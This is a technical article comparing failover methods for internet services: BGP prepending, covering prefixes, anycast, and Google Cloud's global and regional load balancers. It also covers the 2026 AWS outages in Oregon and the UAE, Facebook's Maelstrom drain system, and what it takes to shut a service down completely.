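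Another method, proactive-prepending, avoids the emergency change. The other sites announce Ohio's prefix all the time, but repeat their own network's number in each route's list of networks to make their routes look longer. Routers that prefer the shortest list send users to Ohio, and switch to the backup routes after Ohio withdraws its own.

But many networks prefer a route through a paying customer to a shorter one through a network that pays them nothing. The researchers tested how many targets each site could attract from those that anycast would have sent elsewhere. When the other sites added three repetitions, four of the eight sites with reported results attracted 55% to 58% of these targets. Athens attracted 97%, while one of the Seattle sites attracted only 6%. The researchers attribute the low Seattle figure largely to PEERING's unusual connections. They expect a commercial CDN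 to keep more control, particularly if it announces the longer routes only to networks that also connect to the intended site.

Median failover was about five seconds slower with prepending than with anycast. Prepending five times instead of three helped some sites attract more of their intended users, but added another 20 seconds to the median. This fits the 2001 result, in which a very long backup route was no quicker than having no backup.

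### A smaller prefix inside a larger one

An operator can also prepare a backup by announcing two prefixes of different sizes. The number after the slash in a prefix is how many leading bits its addresses share, so a higher number means a smaller block. For example, 184.164.244.0/24 contains the 256 addresses that begin with 184.164.244. The larger block 184.164.244.0/23 also contains the 256 that begin with 184.164.245.

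The address 184.164.244.10 belongs to both blocks. When a router has a route for each, it uses the one for the smaller block. If Amsterdam alone announces the /24 and all nine sites announce the /23, packets for this address go to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam then fails and withdraws both, routers that no longer have a route for the /24 use the /23 and send the packets to one of the other eight sites. This requires no DNS change and no new announcement. APNIC's *IPv6 anycast possibly done better* (2017) describes a network designed this way, in which withdrawing one location's prefixes moves its traffic to the nearest location in the same region.

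The weakness is that a router with an old, dead route for the /24 will use it instead of the working route for the /23, because routers prefer the smaller block. A packet can also pass through a router that has dropped the /24 route and then reach one that has not. Failover therefore has to wait until path hunting for the /24 ends, which took a median of about 100 seconds in the records of large companies.

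Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic for other companies, saw longer delays when it tried this with spare addresses. It withdrew a smaller block of addresses while a larger one remained, and some packets circled between large internet providers. Most major networks recovered after about six minutes, but Cloudflare has seen the problem last more than ten minutes in other cases. A route collector still showed the withdrawn route over half an hour later.

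Cloudflare then reversed the arrangement, so that a local provider announced the smaller block and Cloudflare the larger one. When the local provider withdrew its block, the stuck route lasted only about 20 seconds. Cloudflare thinks its own withdrawals take longer because it connects to so many networks, any of which may keep an old route. Results from PEERING, a small testbed, may therefore understate how long routes to a larger service take to disappear.

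For a planned drain, Cloudflare advises customers to announce a block of the same size from the new location, wait a few minutes, and then withdraw the old one. Routers then already have a valid replacement route and do not need to hunt for one. After a sudden failure, there is no time for this. Zhu and colleagues tried combining the larger block with reactive-anycast, but this was faster than reactive-anycast alone only for the quickest 20% of failovers, and much slower for the slowest.

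Large companies often announce such overlapping blocks. In routing data from April 2021, Zhu and colleagues looked at the smallest blocks that contained the web servers of very large content and cloud companies. For 39% of these blocks, the same company also announced a larger block around them. The share ranged from 12% to 95% across companies. The data do not show whether the larger block came from other sites or was meant as a backup, so the share that could fail over in this way may be lower than 39%.

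### Control, availability and safety

In a later talk, *Columbia University Community Measurement Resources*, Cunha, Zhu and colleagues from the same research group describe the choice between these methods as a trade-off among three goals: control (sending each user to the best site), availability (fast failover) and safety (keeping a local failure from spreading). They argue that any method based on DNS and BGP must give up some of at least one. Unicast has slow failover, and anycast gives little control. Reactive-anycast does well on control and availability but is less safe, because it changes the settings of every site during a failure. Covering a small block with a larger one keeps control and safety but makes failover slower. Making backup routes less attractive, as prepending does, gives up some control.

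The comparison supports the group's claim but doesn't prove it, because someone could invent a better method. It still helps operators decide which weakness to accept. A company that can tolerate two minutes of downtime might prefer overlapping blocks to an automatic system that can change its routes worldwide.

The talk also reports a new anycast test in which the median failover time was below two seconds, compared with about eight in 2022. By the time of the new test, PEERING had grown to include 32 data centres of the cloud company Vultr, with connections to about 6,000 networks. It could also use 335 Cloudflare locations, though with less control over the announcements. Better connections may explain part of the improvement, because more networks would have a second route ready when the first disappeared.

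A cloud provider can partly avoid the trade-off if it has software or equipment on the customer's side. *PAINTER* (Koch, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which the cloud announces several prefixes through different connections, and a device in the customer's office chooses among them. When one path fails, the device can switch to another in about the time a packet takes to travel to the cloud and back, without waiting for DNS or BGP. The method helps only customers who have such a device.

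### When a failed site keeps its route

All the PEERING failover times start at the moment of withdrawal, so they exclude the time needed to detect a real failure. Three failed tests at 10-second intervals, as in the Route 53 example, take up to 30 seconds, several times as long as the route change that follows.

A site that loses all power cannot send a withdrawal, so its neighbours have to notice that its router has stopped responding. *Staying Alive*, a paper by Landa, Saino and colleagues from the CDN company Fastly, notes that routing can take minutes to detect a failure and find a new path. In a partial failure, it may never respond. If a site's servers break but its router still works, the router can keep announcing the prefix and directing users to a site that cannot serve their requests.

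For this reason, Liang stresses that operators need to link each site's route to the health of its servers. But a link that is too sensitive can cause trouble. BGP does not account for spare capacity at the other sites, so withdrawing a busy site may overload its neighbours. The link can also remove sites whose servers are fine, as happened at Facebook in 2021, when it lost its routes while its servers were still running.

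### Making an address go silent

BGP has no equivalent of Route 53's last-resort mode. If every site withdraws every prefix that contains an address, no valid route to that address remains. The number of sites that must withdraw prefixes depends on how the operator has arranged the backups. The table shows this for 184.164.244.10, which Amsterdam normally serves in a network of nine sites. The times are medians from Zhu and colleagues.

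| Method | What the other eight sites announce | Failover after Amsterdam withdraws | What the operator must withdraw to silence the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicast | Nothing | Waits for new DNS answers | The /24 in Amsterdam |
| Anycast | The same /24 | About 8 seconds | The /24 at all nine sites |
| Proactive-prepending | The same /24, with longer routes | About 5 seconds slower than anycast | The /24 at all nine sites |
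| Covering prefix | The /23 | About 100 seconds for the old routes to clear | The /24 in Amsterdam and the /23 at all nine sites |
| Reactive-anycast | Nothing until Amsterdam fails, then the /24 | About 10 seconds | The /24 in Amsterdam, after disabling the system that would announce it elsewhere |

The order matters most for reactive-anycast. If the operator withdraws Amsterdam's route before disabling the monitoring system, the system may treat the withdrawal as a failure and announce the prefix from the other eight sites. The operator would then have to withdraw the prefix at each of those sites too.

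Removing the /23 also affects the neighbouring addresses that begin with 184.164.245. If another site announces those as a separate /24, they remain reachable but lose their backup. Otherwise, they become unreachable too.

Path hunting slows a failover, but it usually does not keep a service reachable. APNIC Labs' *BGP Zombies at NANOG 93* explains that when a router misses a withdrawal, it keeps sending packets to a neighbour that no longer has the route, and the neighbour discards them. Users therefore lose the service even though some routers still list a path to it.

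The exception is a site that still accepts packets after withdrawing its route. Some users may continue to reach it over stuck routes. Cloudflare plans to deliver packets that arrive after a withdrawal to the customer's own network, so that a drain interrupts fewer people. An operator who wants the address to stop responding would therefore have to block these packets or shut down the servers behind it.

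A provider may not control every announcement, either. Some Cloudflare customers bring their own addresses, and Cloudflare announces them only on request, for example during an attack. The customer can announce the same addresses through another internet provider. If Cloudflare then withdraws them at all its sites, traffic moves to the customer's own network, as the customer intended.

Liang reports that on 29 May 2026 the DNS root servers, which direct resolvers to the servers for .com and other top-level domains, had 2,015 instances run by 12 independent organisations. Some anycast sites announce their routes only to nearby networks, so an address can appear unreachable from another continent while people close to such a site still use it. To confirm that no site still answers at an address, an operator has to test it from many networks.

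A service may keep running after one of its addresses stops responding. DNS may give new users another address, and a device like the one Koch and colleagues describe can switch to another prefix almost at once. To cut off the whole service through routing, the operator has to find all its addresses and withdraw every prefix that covers them.

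## Google's global load balancer: one address for every region

Google Cloud's global load balancer lets a service use one anycast address for all its regions. Google announces the address from the edge of its network, so the address doesn't depend on any one region. Suppose example.com runs in Google's regions in Iowa, South Carolina and Belgium, and a user in Denver normally gets answers from Iowa. If Iowa fails, the user's phone still connects to the same address at the same edge site, and Google's software passes the request to South Carolina instead. Neither the DNS answer nor the public route changes.

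Google sells several load balancers. The global external Application Load Balancer (the global balancer, for short) is the one for web services with users around the world.

### From the edge to the nearest region with room

Google Cloud's *Request distribution for external Application Load Balancers* describes how Google chooses a region once Maglev has passed a request to a front end at the edge. This edge front end picks the closest region, by network round-trip time, where the customer has backends with a capacity above zero. If all the backends there are full, it can choose another region. An inner front end in the chosen region then receives the request and picks a healthy backend.

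The customer decides when each group of backends is full by setting a target, either a number of requests per second or a level of machine use, and a multiplier called the capacity scaler. A group with a target of 1,000 requests per second and a scaler of 0.5 is full at 500. The edge front ends receive regular reports of used and configured capacity.

Health check results go to the inner front ends and don't change a region's configured capacity, so an edge front end may still send a request to Iowa even if every server there fails its checks. The inner front end there finds no healthy backend and may pass the request to another region, but Google warns that it does not try every combination of regions. Google advises customers who want to drain a region to set its capacity scaler to zero instead of making its servers fail their checks. The edge front ends then don't send requests to that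 region.

Google Cloud's *Advanced load balancing optimizations* describes an optional feature, automatic draining, that sets a group's capacity to zero when fewer than 25% of its servers pass their checks. The feature restores the capacity once at least 35% have passed for 60 seconds. It works only while the failing groups make up less than half of all groups. If example.com has one group in each of its three regions, the feature can drain one region (33%) but not two (67%). In a service with only two such regions, one failed region is 50% of the groups, so the feature never drains it.

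Many failures affect only some of a group's servers. The balancer first shifts the failed servers' traffic to healthy servers in the same group. By default, it tries to send traffic to another group when fewer than 70% of the servers are healthy. In a group of ten, traffic can stay after three failures, but a fourth triggers the shift. Each front end makes this decision independently, so traffic from different cities may be rerouted at slightly different times.

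### Requests in progress

Each request uses two connections, one from the phone to the front end and one from the front end to the backend. If Iowa loses power, only the second breaks, so the phone can keep its connection to the front end, and its next request goes to South Carolina. With Route 53, the phone connects directly to the region and has to make a new connection after a failover.

A request that a server in Iowa was already processing may be lost. By default, the front end waits up to 30 seconds for the backend's complete response. If only part has arrived by then, the front end can pass that part on, so a user may receive an incomplete file. Google tells customers to build retries into their client software and says they can also configure the balancer to retry failed requests. A retry is harmless when someone is reading a page, but it could repeat a payment if the first server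 completed it just before failing.

During a drain, only new work goes to other regions. Google Cloud's *Application capacity optimizations with global load balancing* explains that existing connections to a backend do not move unless that backend becomes unavailable.

### Automatic failover for Cloud Run

Cloud Run is a Google service that runs customers' programs without making them manage servers. Until recently, it lacked this kind of automatic failover because the balancer doesn't run its usual health checks on Cloud Run backends. Google Cloud's *Serve traffic from multiple regions* warns that the basic setup does not reroute requests when the service in one region stops responding or returns errors. Users near Belgium could keep getting errors while the service in Iowa worked, until an operator ran a command to remove Belgium from the balancer.

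Google announced an automatic alternative, called service health, on 20 July 2026. Ouchi and Chao (2026) promise failover "within seconds" in *Making highly available, multi-region Cloud Run services just got easier*, but give no test results. Each running copy of the program answers a repeated test called a readiness probe. Cloud Run combines the results into one status for the region and reports it to the balancer. If the status is unhealthy, the balancer sends users to another region, then brings them back gradually after the failed region recovers.

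Google Cloud's *Automate cross-region failover with Cloud Run service health* lists several limits. The customer must keep at least one copy of the program running in each region, since Cloud Run otherwise has nothing to test. If a version has no probe, its status is unknown, and the load balancer treats it as healthy.

The balancer may also fail to reroute users after a deliberate shutdown. If an operator deletes the service in Belgium, Cloud Run does not report it as unhealthy, so the balancer may keep sending European users there. A crash would have moved them to another region. An operator who wants those users to move should remove Belgium from the balancer before deleting the service.

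Service health also can't help when a dependency shared by every region fails. If example.com's only database is in Iowa and fails, the programs in all three regions lose it. If the probes test the database, they will fail in every region. Otherwise, the balancer can keep sending users to programs that can't serve them. Ouchi and Chao advise customers to run the service in two or more regions at once and to keep a copy of every layer, including the database, in another region.

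### When no backend is healthy

When every health check fails, Route 53's last-resort mode keeps giving out addresses, whereas Google's global balancer normally returns an error. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot issues with external Application Load Balancers*, if an inner front end cannot find a healthy backend, the global balancer returns a code such as 503 ("Service Unavailable"), and the older classic version always returns 502 ("Bad Gateway").

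Google's passthrough balancers forward packets without terminating the user's connection, so the user connects directly to the backend. Google Cloud's *Traffic distribution for regional external passthrough Network Load Balancers* describes a rule much like last-resort mode. If all the backends are unhealthy, the balancer sends new connections to all of them. Customers with separate failover backends can choose to drop new connections instead. Even then, existing web connections stay on an unhealthy backend by default for as long as it responds.

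| Google balancer | New traffic when every backend is unhealthy |
|---|---|
| Global Application Load Balancer | Normally gets an error such as 503 |
| Classic Application Load Balancer | Normally gets error 502 |
| Regional external Application Load Balancer | Normally gets an error such as 503 |
| Regional passthrough, no failover backends | Goes to all backends |
| Regional passthrough, with failover backends | Goes to all primary backends, unless the customer has chosen to drop it |

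Setting every weight to zero wouldn't switch off a regional passthrough balancer either. When a customer uses weights without failover backends, the balancer sends traffic to zero-weight backends if there are no others. By contrast, Route 53 never returned the zero-weight record in AWS's test.

Making every health check fail comes closer to turning off the global balancer, but it is still unreliable. Google warns that the balancer may sometimes send traffic to an unhealthy backend. Automatic draining would not prevent this, because it stops working when half or more of the groups are failing. As soon as servers in one region pass their checks again, the balancer can resume sending users to them.

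The operators could instead block Google's front ends in the firewall on their own servers. Requests would then not reach the servers, but users could still reach the balancer and would get errors from it. To reject requests at the edge, the operators need Cloud Armor, Google's filter for incoming traffic, as Google Cloud's *External Application Load Balancer overview* explains.

The operators can also delete the forwarding rule, the setting that connects the address to the balancer. Google's front ends accept connections only on ports that have a forwarding rule, so one deletion closes the address worldwide, even if Google's sites continue to announce the prefix. But the deletion requires a working control plane, and it may not stop the service if the customer has prepared a backup.

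### A backup for the balancer itself

The global balancer can itself fail everywhere, because a change to its settings applies worldwide. Google acknowledges that its global control plane leaves some chance of a failure across several regions, so it describes how to use regional balancers as a backup. Each regional balancer runs within a single region on Envoy, an open-source program, and is isolated from the global balancer's infrastructure there.

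In the active-passive arrangement, Cloud DNS normally gives out the global balancer's address. If its tests of that balancer fail from at least two of the three source regions, it gives out the regional balancers' addresses instead. With a TTL of 60 seconds, a test every 30 seconds and a threshold of three failures, the formula used for Route 53 gives an outage of up to 150 seconds. After the switch, users far from the regional balancers may find the service slower, because they no longer connect to a nearby front end or receive content from Google's edge cache. Cloud DNS automatically switches back when the global balancer passes the tests again.

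Now suppose the operators of example.com want to shut the service down and delete the global forwarding rule:

1. The global address stops accepting connections, and users who depend on it lose the service.
2. Cloud DNS's tests fail from all three source regions, as they would if the global balancer had broken.
3. Cloud DNS starts giving out the addresses of the regional balancers in Iowa, South Carolina and Belgium.
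4. Users connect to those balancers, which pass their requests to backends that never stopped running.

The service is back within a few minutes, now with three addresses instead of one. To prevent this, the operators also have to remove the regional balancers, preferably first. Few users would notice their removal while the global balancer still works. Deleting the global forwarding rule would then leave Cloud DNS with no working address to return.

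A filter on the global balancer has the same weakness. The regional backup balancers do not inherit its Cloud Armor rules, so Google tells customers to set up equivalent rules on them. If an operator blocks all requests at the global balancer and the block also stops the health checks, Cloud DNS will send users to regional balancers that may not have that rule.

Google also describes an active-active arrangement, in which the global balancer sends every request through a regional one. If the global balancer fails, DNS sends users straight to the regional balancers. Either way, every request to the backends passes through a regional balancer, so removing all the regional balancers cuts off the backends. The global front end might still serve some pages from its cache.

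An idle backup may turn out to be broken when it is needed, so Cloud DNS can send a small share of real traffic to the regional balancers, typically a ratio of 0.1, or 10%. Operators can fail over manually by setting the ratio to 1, which sends all traffic there. Sending some traffic there in advance also means that some users already have a regional address when operators delete the global forwarding rule, so their service may continue without interruption.

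Google released a newer global passthrough load balancer as a preview on 31 July 2026, according to Google Cloud's *release notes*. Google Cloud's *Global external passthrough Network Load Balancer overview* says the balancer has two anycast addresses, each with separate servers and a separate control plane. A client that cannot connect to one address must try the other, so failover depends on the client's software and needs no new DNS answer. Blocking only one address would leave the service available to every client that tries both.

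### What the remaining regions must carry

Failover succeeds only if the other regions can handle the extra traffic. Suppose each of example.com's three regions can process 1,000 requests per second and receives 600, a load of 60%. If Iowa fails, the other two have to handle all 1,800 requests per second. Their combined capacity is 2,000, so their average load rises to 90%.

The two regions may not share the load equally, because the balancer fills the closest region first. If South Carolina is the closest alternative for all of Iowa's users, it takes 400 of their requests per second and reaches 100% of its configured capacity. The other 200 go to Belgium, which then runs at 80%. If South Carolina's servers become unstable at 950 requests per second, the customer's target of 1,000 is too high, even though the total capacity looks sufficient.

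By the earlier rule for spare capacity, three regions can lose one without overloading the other two only if each starts at 67% of capacity or less. If they start at 80%, the remaining two would have to run at 120%. According to Google's account of overflow, last reviewed in 2018, the balancer then spreads the excess so that every region exceeds its capacity by the same proportion, here 20%. But the troubleshooting guide lists full regions among the causes of the "no healthy backend" error, so some requests may fail.

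The same 2018 guidance suggests that customers can save money by running machines closer to their limits, because other regions can absorb a local peak. This works while every region is up, but a failover needs the same spare capacity. If all three regions run at 90% and one fails, the other two are left with a load equal to 135% of their capacity.

Autoscaling, which adds machines as load rises and removes them as it falls, may not help in time. New machines often take a few minutes to become ready. A customer may also reach its quota, the limit on how many machines it can run in a region, and raising the quota can take hours or days. Google Cloud advises customers not to rely on creating virtual machines to recover critical services. The surviving regions in the 60% example can carry the load without new machines, but at 80% they would be overloaded until new machines were ready.

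Autoscaling can cause a second outage when users move from the global balancer to the regional ones. If both use the same servers, those servers may receive little traffic while DNS answers are changing. The autoscaler can then remove machines as if demand had fallen, just before the users return. For example, 30 machines at 60% load do the work of 18 fully busy ones. If the autoscaler cuts the group to 10 during the gap, the returning users will need 180% of its capacity.

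To avoid this, Google tells customers to limit how quickly the autoscaler can remove machines and to base its decisions only on processor use. It also advises against setting targets in requests per second for shared servers, since the global and regional balancers could each send the full target rate during the changeover. The regional balancers also need spare capacity. All Envoy-based balancers in the same region and customer network share a pool of proxies, so a failover that uses up the pool can disrupt other services there.

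Spillover can also spread an overload from one region to the next. To limit this, Google offers traffic isolation, a preview feature that keeps requests in the region nearest the user even when that region is full. In its default mode, requests still move to another region if the nearest one is unhealthy. A strict mode, which Google describes for balancers that run on Envoy proxies, drops those requests instead. In strict mode, switching off Iowa would stop the service for the users nearest to it, even if South Carolina and Belgium had spare capacity.

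## Two regional outages of 2026: Oregon and the United Arab Emirates

Two AWS outages in 2026 tested how well customers could leave a failed region. In July, a network fault cut the Oregon region off from the outside for 20 minutes. In March, drone strikes disabled two of the three availability zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a zone in Bahrain.

### Oregon: 20 minutes without outside connections

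At 10:55 UTC on 24 July, network devices that carry traffic between the Oregon region and the Seattle area developed a fault. Servers in the region could still reach each other, but connections into and out of it timed out. *AWS Operational Issues in US-WEST-2* (2026), a status page from the cloud networking company Alkira, reproduces AWS's closing summary. An automatic alert reached AWS's engineers at 11:01, and their first measures began to restore connections at 11:15. Routes changed again between 11:47 and 11:59 as the network settled, and some customers lost contact a second time. Companies whose private lines to AWS all ran through one building in Seattle had to wait until 12:12 to reconnect.

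Running servers in several Oregon zones did not help, because the fault was in the connection between the whole region and the outside. A health check run from inside the region would probably have passed throughout, since traffic there flowed normally.

AWS first announced the problem at 11:40, 25 minutes after connections began to return. *The July 24, 2026 AWS us-west-2 Outage* (2026), an article by the monitoring company IncidentHub, lists 12 incidents at other companies that AWS's fault caused or may have caused, 11 of which were open by 11:40. An operator who waited for AWS's announcement before moving traffic would have been affected for the whole first interruption.

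SendGrid, an email delivery company, began investigating low success rates at about 11:09 UTC and had removed AWS's Oregon region (us-west-2) from load balancing by 11:21, according to updates reproduced in IsDown's *AWS us-west-2 DNS Health Checks Fired* (2026). The updates give the times as 4:09 and 4:21 "PST", but these must be in daylight time, because in standard time the investigation would have started three minutes after the post that announced it. SendGrid said that mail sending continued and that it expected no effect on customers.

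The incident's title suggests that health checks triggered the alert but people took Oregon out of service. They did so 26 minutes after the fault began and six minutes after AWS's first repair, too late to help during most of the first interruption. The removal would have protected SendGrid from the second interruption if Oregon was still out of service at 11:47. Mail kept flowing before the removal, so sending presumably did not depend on Oregon alone.

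The 14 minutes before the alarm were also long compared with the 30 seconds that three failed tests took in the earlier Route 53 example. SendGrid did not explain the delay in its updates. Its checks may have kept passing during a partial fault, as Route 53's do when more than 18% of checkers still get through.

### Customers that waited for Oregon

SparkPost, another email company, did not move its Oregon traffic. SparkPost's *Partial Outage and Delivery Issues in US-West-2 Region* (2026) first reported delivery problems at 11:14 UTC. At 11:53, outbound mail from its US West region was blocked, and SparkPost was accepting new messages and queuing them until AWS recovered. Delivery restarted at 12:08. Engineers were still adjusting the system to handle the backlog at 17:29 and closed the incident at 18:44. The updates mention no attempt to send the mail from another region and no reason for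 keeping it in Oregon.

NinjaOne, which manages computers for other companies, had a similar delay. Its software on customers' devices could not reach the servers during the outage, so it waited for increasingly long, partly random intervals between attempts, a common way to stop every device from reconnecting at once. According to IncidentHub, more than 150,000 devices reconnected in one hour that afternoon, and NinjaOne had to add capacity to the service that processes their status. NinjaOne closed its incident at 21:28, nine and a half hours after AWS restored all the main routes.

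These closing times can exaggerate the harm. SendGrid expected no effect on customers but kept its incident open until 19:31, longer than SparkPost did. StatusHub, which hosts status pages, kept three incidents open only because AWS had not closed its own. SparkPost's and NinjaOne's backlogs are better evidence of how long the effects lasted.

Other companies could use systems elsewhere. Bambu Lab, which makes 3D printers, moved traffic to healthy regions where it could. Alkira saw no effect on its services and credited active redundancy, meaning that spare systems were already running.

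### The UAE loses two zones

On 1 March 2026, at about 12:30 UTC, objects struck an AWS data centre in the UAE and started a fire. The fire department shut off the power, including the generators. AWS's *Elevated API issues and Launch Failures* (2026), a log of the company's incident posts, first mentions trouble in the region at 12:51. AWS later attributed the damage there and in Bahrain to drone strikes. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran carried out the strikes.

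The fire disabled one zone, az2. By 14:09, AWS had moved traffic for most of its own services to the other two zones, az1 and az3. Customers with working copies in several zones stayed online, and so did Amazon's storage service S3, which AWS designed to survive the loss of one zone.

Customers who needed new servers had more trouble. At 16:59, AWS warned that extra demand in the two working zones was slowing launches and that some server types might be unavailable. Customers also struggled to move a public address from a dead server to its replacement, so a new server could be ready while users were still directed to the old one. AWS reported a fix at 02:01 on 2 March, more than 13 hours after the strike.

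Four hours later the outage worsened sharply. AWS reported new connectivity problems at 05:59 and confirmed at 06:46 that az3 had also lost power. Servers already running in az1 should have been unaffected, but customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region. S3 and Amazon's DynamoDB database had high error rates. The failures also disrupted Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models, and the web console and command-line tools that customers use to manage their systems.

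The az1 zone had power but could not take new work. Starting a server requires the control plane, which was returning errors across the region. On 3 March, AWS said it would relax its limits on new servers once its foundational services had recovered and it had enough capacity.

If three zones follow the earlier rule for spare capacity and are just large enough to survive the loss of one, each can carry half of the peak load. With two zones gone, the third can carry only that half, even if every control system works. AWS did not say in its posts how large or how full az1 was, so its actual shortage may have been smaller or greater.

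Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026) is a status page for customers who run Red Hat's software on AWS. At 13:37 on 2 March, almost seven hours after AWS had said that no new servers could start, it still advised customers to schedule work in another zone. That would have helped only those with spare room on servers already running in az1. At 17:52, Red Hat instead told customers to restore their systems from remote backups in other regions.

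### The advice to leave, and the delay in Bahrain

AWS had suggested using other regions since the first afternoon. After az3 failed, it recommended that customers fail over to another region if they could, and at 14:22 on 2 March it told them to start their disaster recovery plans, ideally using regions in Europe. At 00:20 on 3 March, it advised customers in both the UAE and Bahrain to update their applications to direct traffic elsewhere. Customers without automatic failover had to make that change themselves during the emergency.

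AWS's Bahrain region began having problems at 05:56 on 2 March, within minutes of the second failure in the UAE. A strike close to an AWS facility had damaged it and cut power to one zone. A customer in the UAE with nearby Bahrain as its backup would have found both regions damaged that morning. AWS now suggested regions in the United States, Europe and Asia Pacific.

AWS also posted about delays in sending DNS changes to Route 53's servers in the Bahrain region. Pingoru's *Service impact* (2026), a monitoring site's copy of that post, dates it to 07:09 UTC. A customer could change a DNS record to point to Europe, but a resolver that queried one of those servers might still get the old address. The delays probably affected people near Bahrain most, because DNS queries usually go to a nearby server.

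This illustrates why AWS tells customers to enter a standby address before an emergency. Route 53 sends health check results to its DNS servers separately from changes to records, and the post reports a delay only for record changes. Failover with a record already in place may therefore have worked normally, although AWS has published no figures on it.

On 2 March, AWS expected repairs to take at least a day. On 30 April, it said that the Bahrain region was unavailable, after a second zone there failed that month, and that the UAE region could not reliably support customers' applications. Some work continued in the UAE, but AWS now expected repairs in both regions to take several months.

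On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover anything that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in az2 in the UAE. It was still trying to recover resources from az1, az3 and the services that span the UAE's zones. AWS promised updates on the UAE in the coming months and on Bahrain in early 2027. As of 13 November, it had not posted a newer update in its public log.

### What decided whether a service continued

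The two outages required different preparations. The table compares them for customers with different arrangements.

| What the customer had beforehand | Oregon | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in one zone | Out of reach until routes returned | Down if they were in az2 or az3 |
| Servers in every zone | Out of reach until routes returned | Up after the first zone failed, then left with az1 |
| A backup in another region | Restoring it would probably have taken longer than the outage | Could rebuild the service elsewhere |
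| A running copy in another region, with data and spare capacity | Could move users there | Could move users there |

A running copy mattered most in Oregon, because the fault was too short for almost any other recovery method to help. In the UAE, a customer with only a backup could still restore service, but first had to start servers in another region, load the data and redirect users. AWS said in September that most affected UAE customers had resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

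The data also had to exist elsewhere, or remain accessible long enough to copy. On 3 March, customers could again store new files in the UAE's S3 service and read them back, but many requests for older files still failed. In Bahrain, AWS urged customers to copy their data out while the other zones still worked, and most moved before the second zone failed in April. Customers who had neither moved nor made a remote backup lost their data there.

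AWS told customers to choose a region based on the delay their users could accept and their data residency requirements, the legal or contractual limits on where they could keep data. A company that had to keep all its data in the UAE could not have followed the advice to move to Europe. It would have needed another provider in the country or permission to move the data. AWS's posts do not name any customer that these requirements prevented from moving, so it is unclear how often this happened.

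### Maelstrom and rehearsed drains

By 2018, Facebook was already routinely practising for the loss of a data centre. *Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza et al., 2018) describes the software Facebook used to drain traffic from a failing data centre and later bring it back. Maelstrom was a forerunner of the power-off tests that Meta described in 2026.

An operator starts a runbook, a stored plan of tasks such as shifting traffic, moving data, restarting programs or changing settings. The plan records which tasks must finish before others can begin. Maelstrom follows that order and runs independent tasks at the same time. Before and after each task, it checks conditions such as whether a service is healthy or its traffic has fallen to zero.

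Maelstrom moves most traffic in steps. To drain web traffic, it might shift 20% at a time and pause between steps so that caches elsewhere can fill. It monitors the health of the data centres receiving the traffic and adjusts the pace. If a task takes unusually long compared with earlier runs, Maelstrom alerts an operator. Operators can skip some steps or conditions in an emergency, when speed may matter more than avoiding a brief slowdown.

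The order depends on how the services use each other:

- **Web servers and backends:** Users leave the web servers before the backends behind them are drained. If the backends went first, the web servers would have to send their requests to a distant data centre, and pages would load more slowly.
- **Caches:** Readers leave before Maelstrom stops the messages that mark old entries as invalid. Otherwise they could receive outdated data.
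- **Messaging:** New sessions go elsewhere first. Maelstrom then closes the remaining ones, which makes those users reconnect to another data centre.
- **Databases:** A copy in another data centre becomes the main one, and traffic then moves to it.

The order also matters when operators restore traffic. In one test, they restored web traffic after 55 minutes while a backend it depended on was still drained. Errors rose in proportion to the traffic and stopped only when the operators restored the backend at minute 375. They then added the missing dependency to the runbook.

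The early tests took more than 10 hours, although they covered only web servers. By 2018, Facebook was running several automated tests a week, at different times of day, on hundreds of services. It also held quarterly "storm tests", in which engineers stopped copying data to a data centre and isolated it from the network. Storm tests are closer to the UAE outage than normal drains are, because a normal drain leaves the old site available.

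Veeraraghavan and colleagues give these times from a real disaster:

| Traffic | Time to drain | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Main website | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| All user-facing services | 40 minutes | Not given |
| All services, including internal ones | 110 minutes | 2 hours |

Draining all services one after another would have taken about six times as long. In another case, damaged fibre cables cut the network capacity between one data centre and the rest by more than 85%. Maelstrom moved most user-facing traffic away in about 17 minutes and everything in about an hour and a half. The operators then used the remaining capacity to keep the data stored there up to date, which made it easier to move traffic back.

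Facebook credited Maelstrom with helping in more than 100 incidents over four years. That count includes software faults, which were much more common than the power or network failures that took out one or more data centres a handful of times a year. The count is good evidence that the system worked outside tests, but weaker evidence of how it would handle the sudden destruction of a site.

Facebook often had time to act because most failures affected only part of a data centre, and it knew about one hurricane roughly a week before landfall. A drone strike gives no such warning, so data stored only at the site may be lost before a drain can begin. A drain can also spread a failure caused by harmful requests, because it moves those requests to the next data centre. Facebook limited this risk by moving a small share of traffic first and checking the result.

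### When someone shuts a region on purpose

If an operator shut down one data centre of a service as well prepared as Facebook was in 2018, the service's engineers would start a runbook they already used every week. Other data centres would be serving the site's users within about 40 minutes, provided the site stayed reachable during the drain. If the operator cut the power without warning, users would have to reconnect, but the copies of the service in other data centres would still be running.

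The software that performs the drain would also be difficult to disable. Facebook ran several copies of Maelstrom in different data centres, so that at least one would survive a regional disaster. Engineers could also run a minimal version on any of their development servers.

A service that exists only in the closed region would stop serving users, but cutting its network connection might not stop all of its work. In Oregon, servers kept running and communicating with each other while outsiders could not reach them. SparkPost's queued messages went out after the connection returned, and NinjaOne's devices reconnected without anyone restarting them. To end the work, an operator has to stop the servers and deal with any queues that could restart it later.

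The time between shutdowns also matters. UAE customers had more than 17 hours between the first strike and the first sign of trouble in az3, and Bahrain's customers had weeks before the second zone failed. Shutting down a service's regions one by one gives its engineers similar chances to move data and start new copies. At the speeds Facebook reported in 2018, two hours between shutdowns would have been enough to move all traffic out of the next data centre, if the others had room for it.

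## Outages in which the servers ran but traffic could not reach them

In Oregon, a network fault kept users from reaching working servers for 20 minutes. Three larger failures, at Facebook in 2021 and at AWS and Microsoft in October 2025, kept users from reaching working servers for hours. Each of these three began with a mistake or a software fault in the systems that direct traffic, and automatic systems then made the outage worse.

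### Facebook loses its names

Facebook's large data centres stored the data and did most of the computing, while smaller sites connected them to the internet. When someone opened the app, the request went to the nearest small site and then across the backbone, Facebook's private long-distance network, to a data centre. The small sites also held Facebook's authoritative DNS servers and announced those servers' addresses through BGP.

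Facebook (2021) reported the day after its 4 October outage that the cause was a command run during routine maintenance. The command, meant only to assess the backbone's available capacity, disconnected the entire backbone. Facebook had a tool for checking such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

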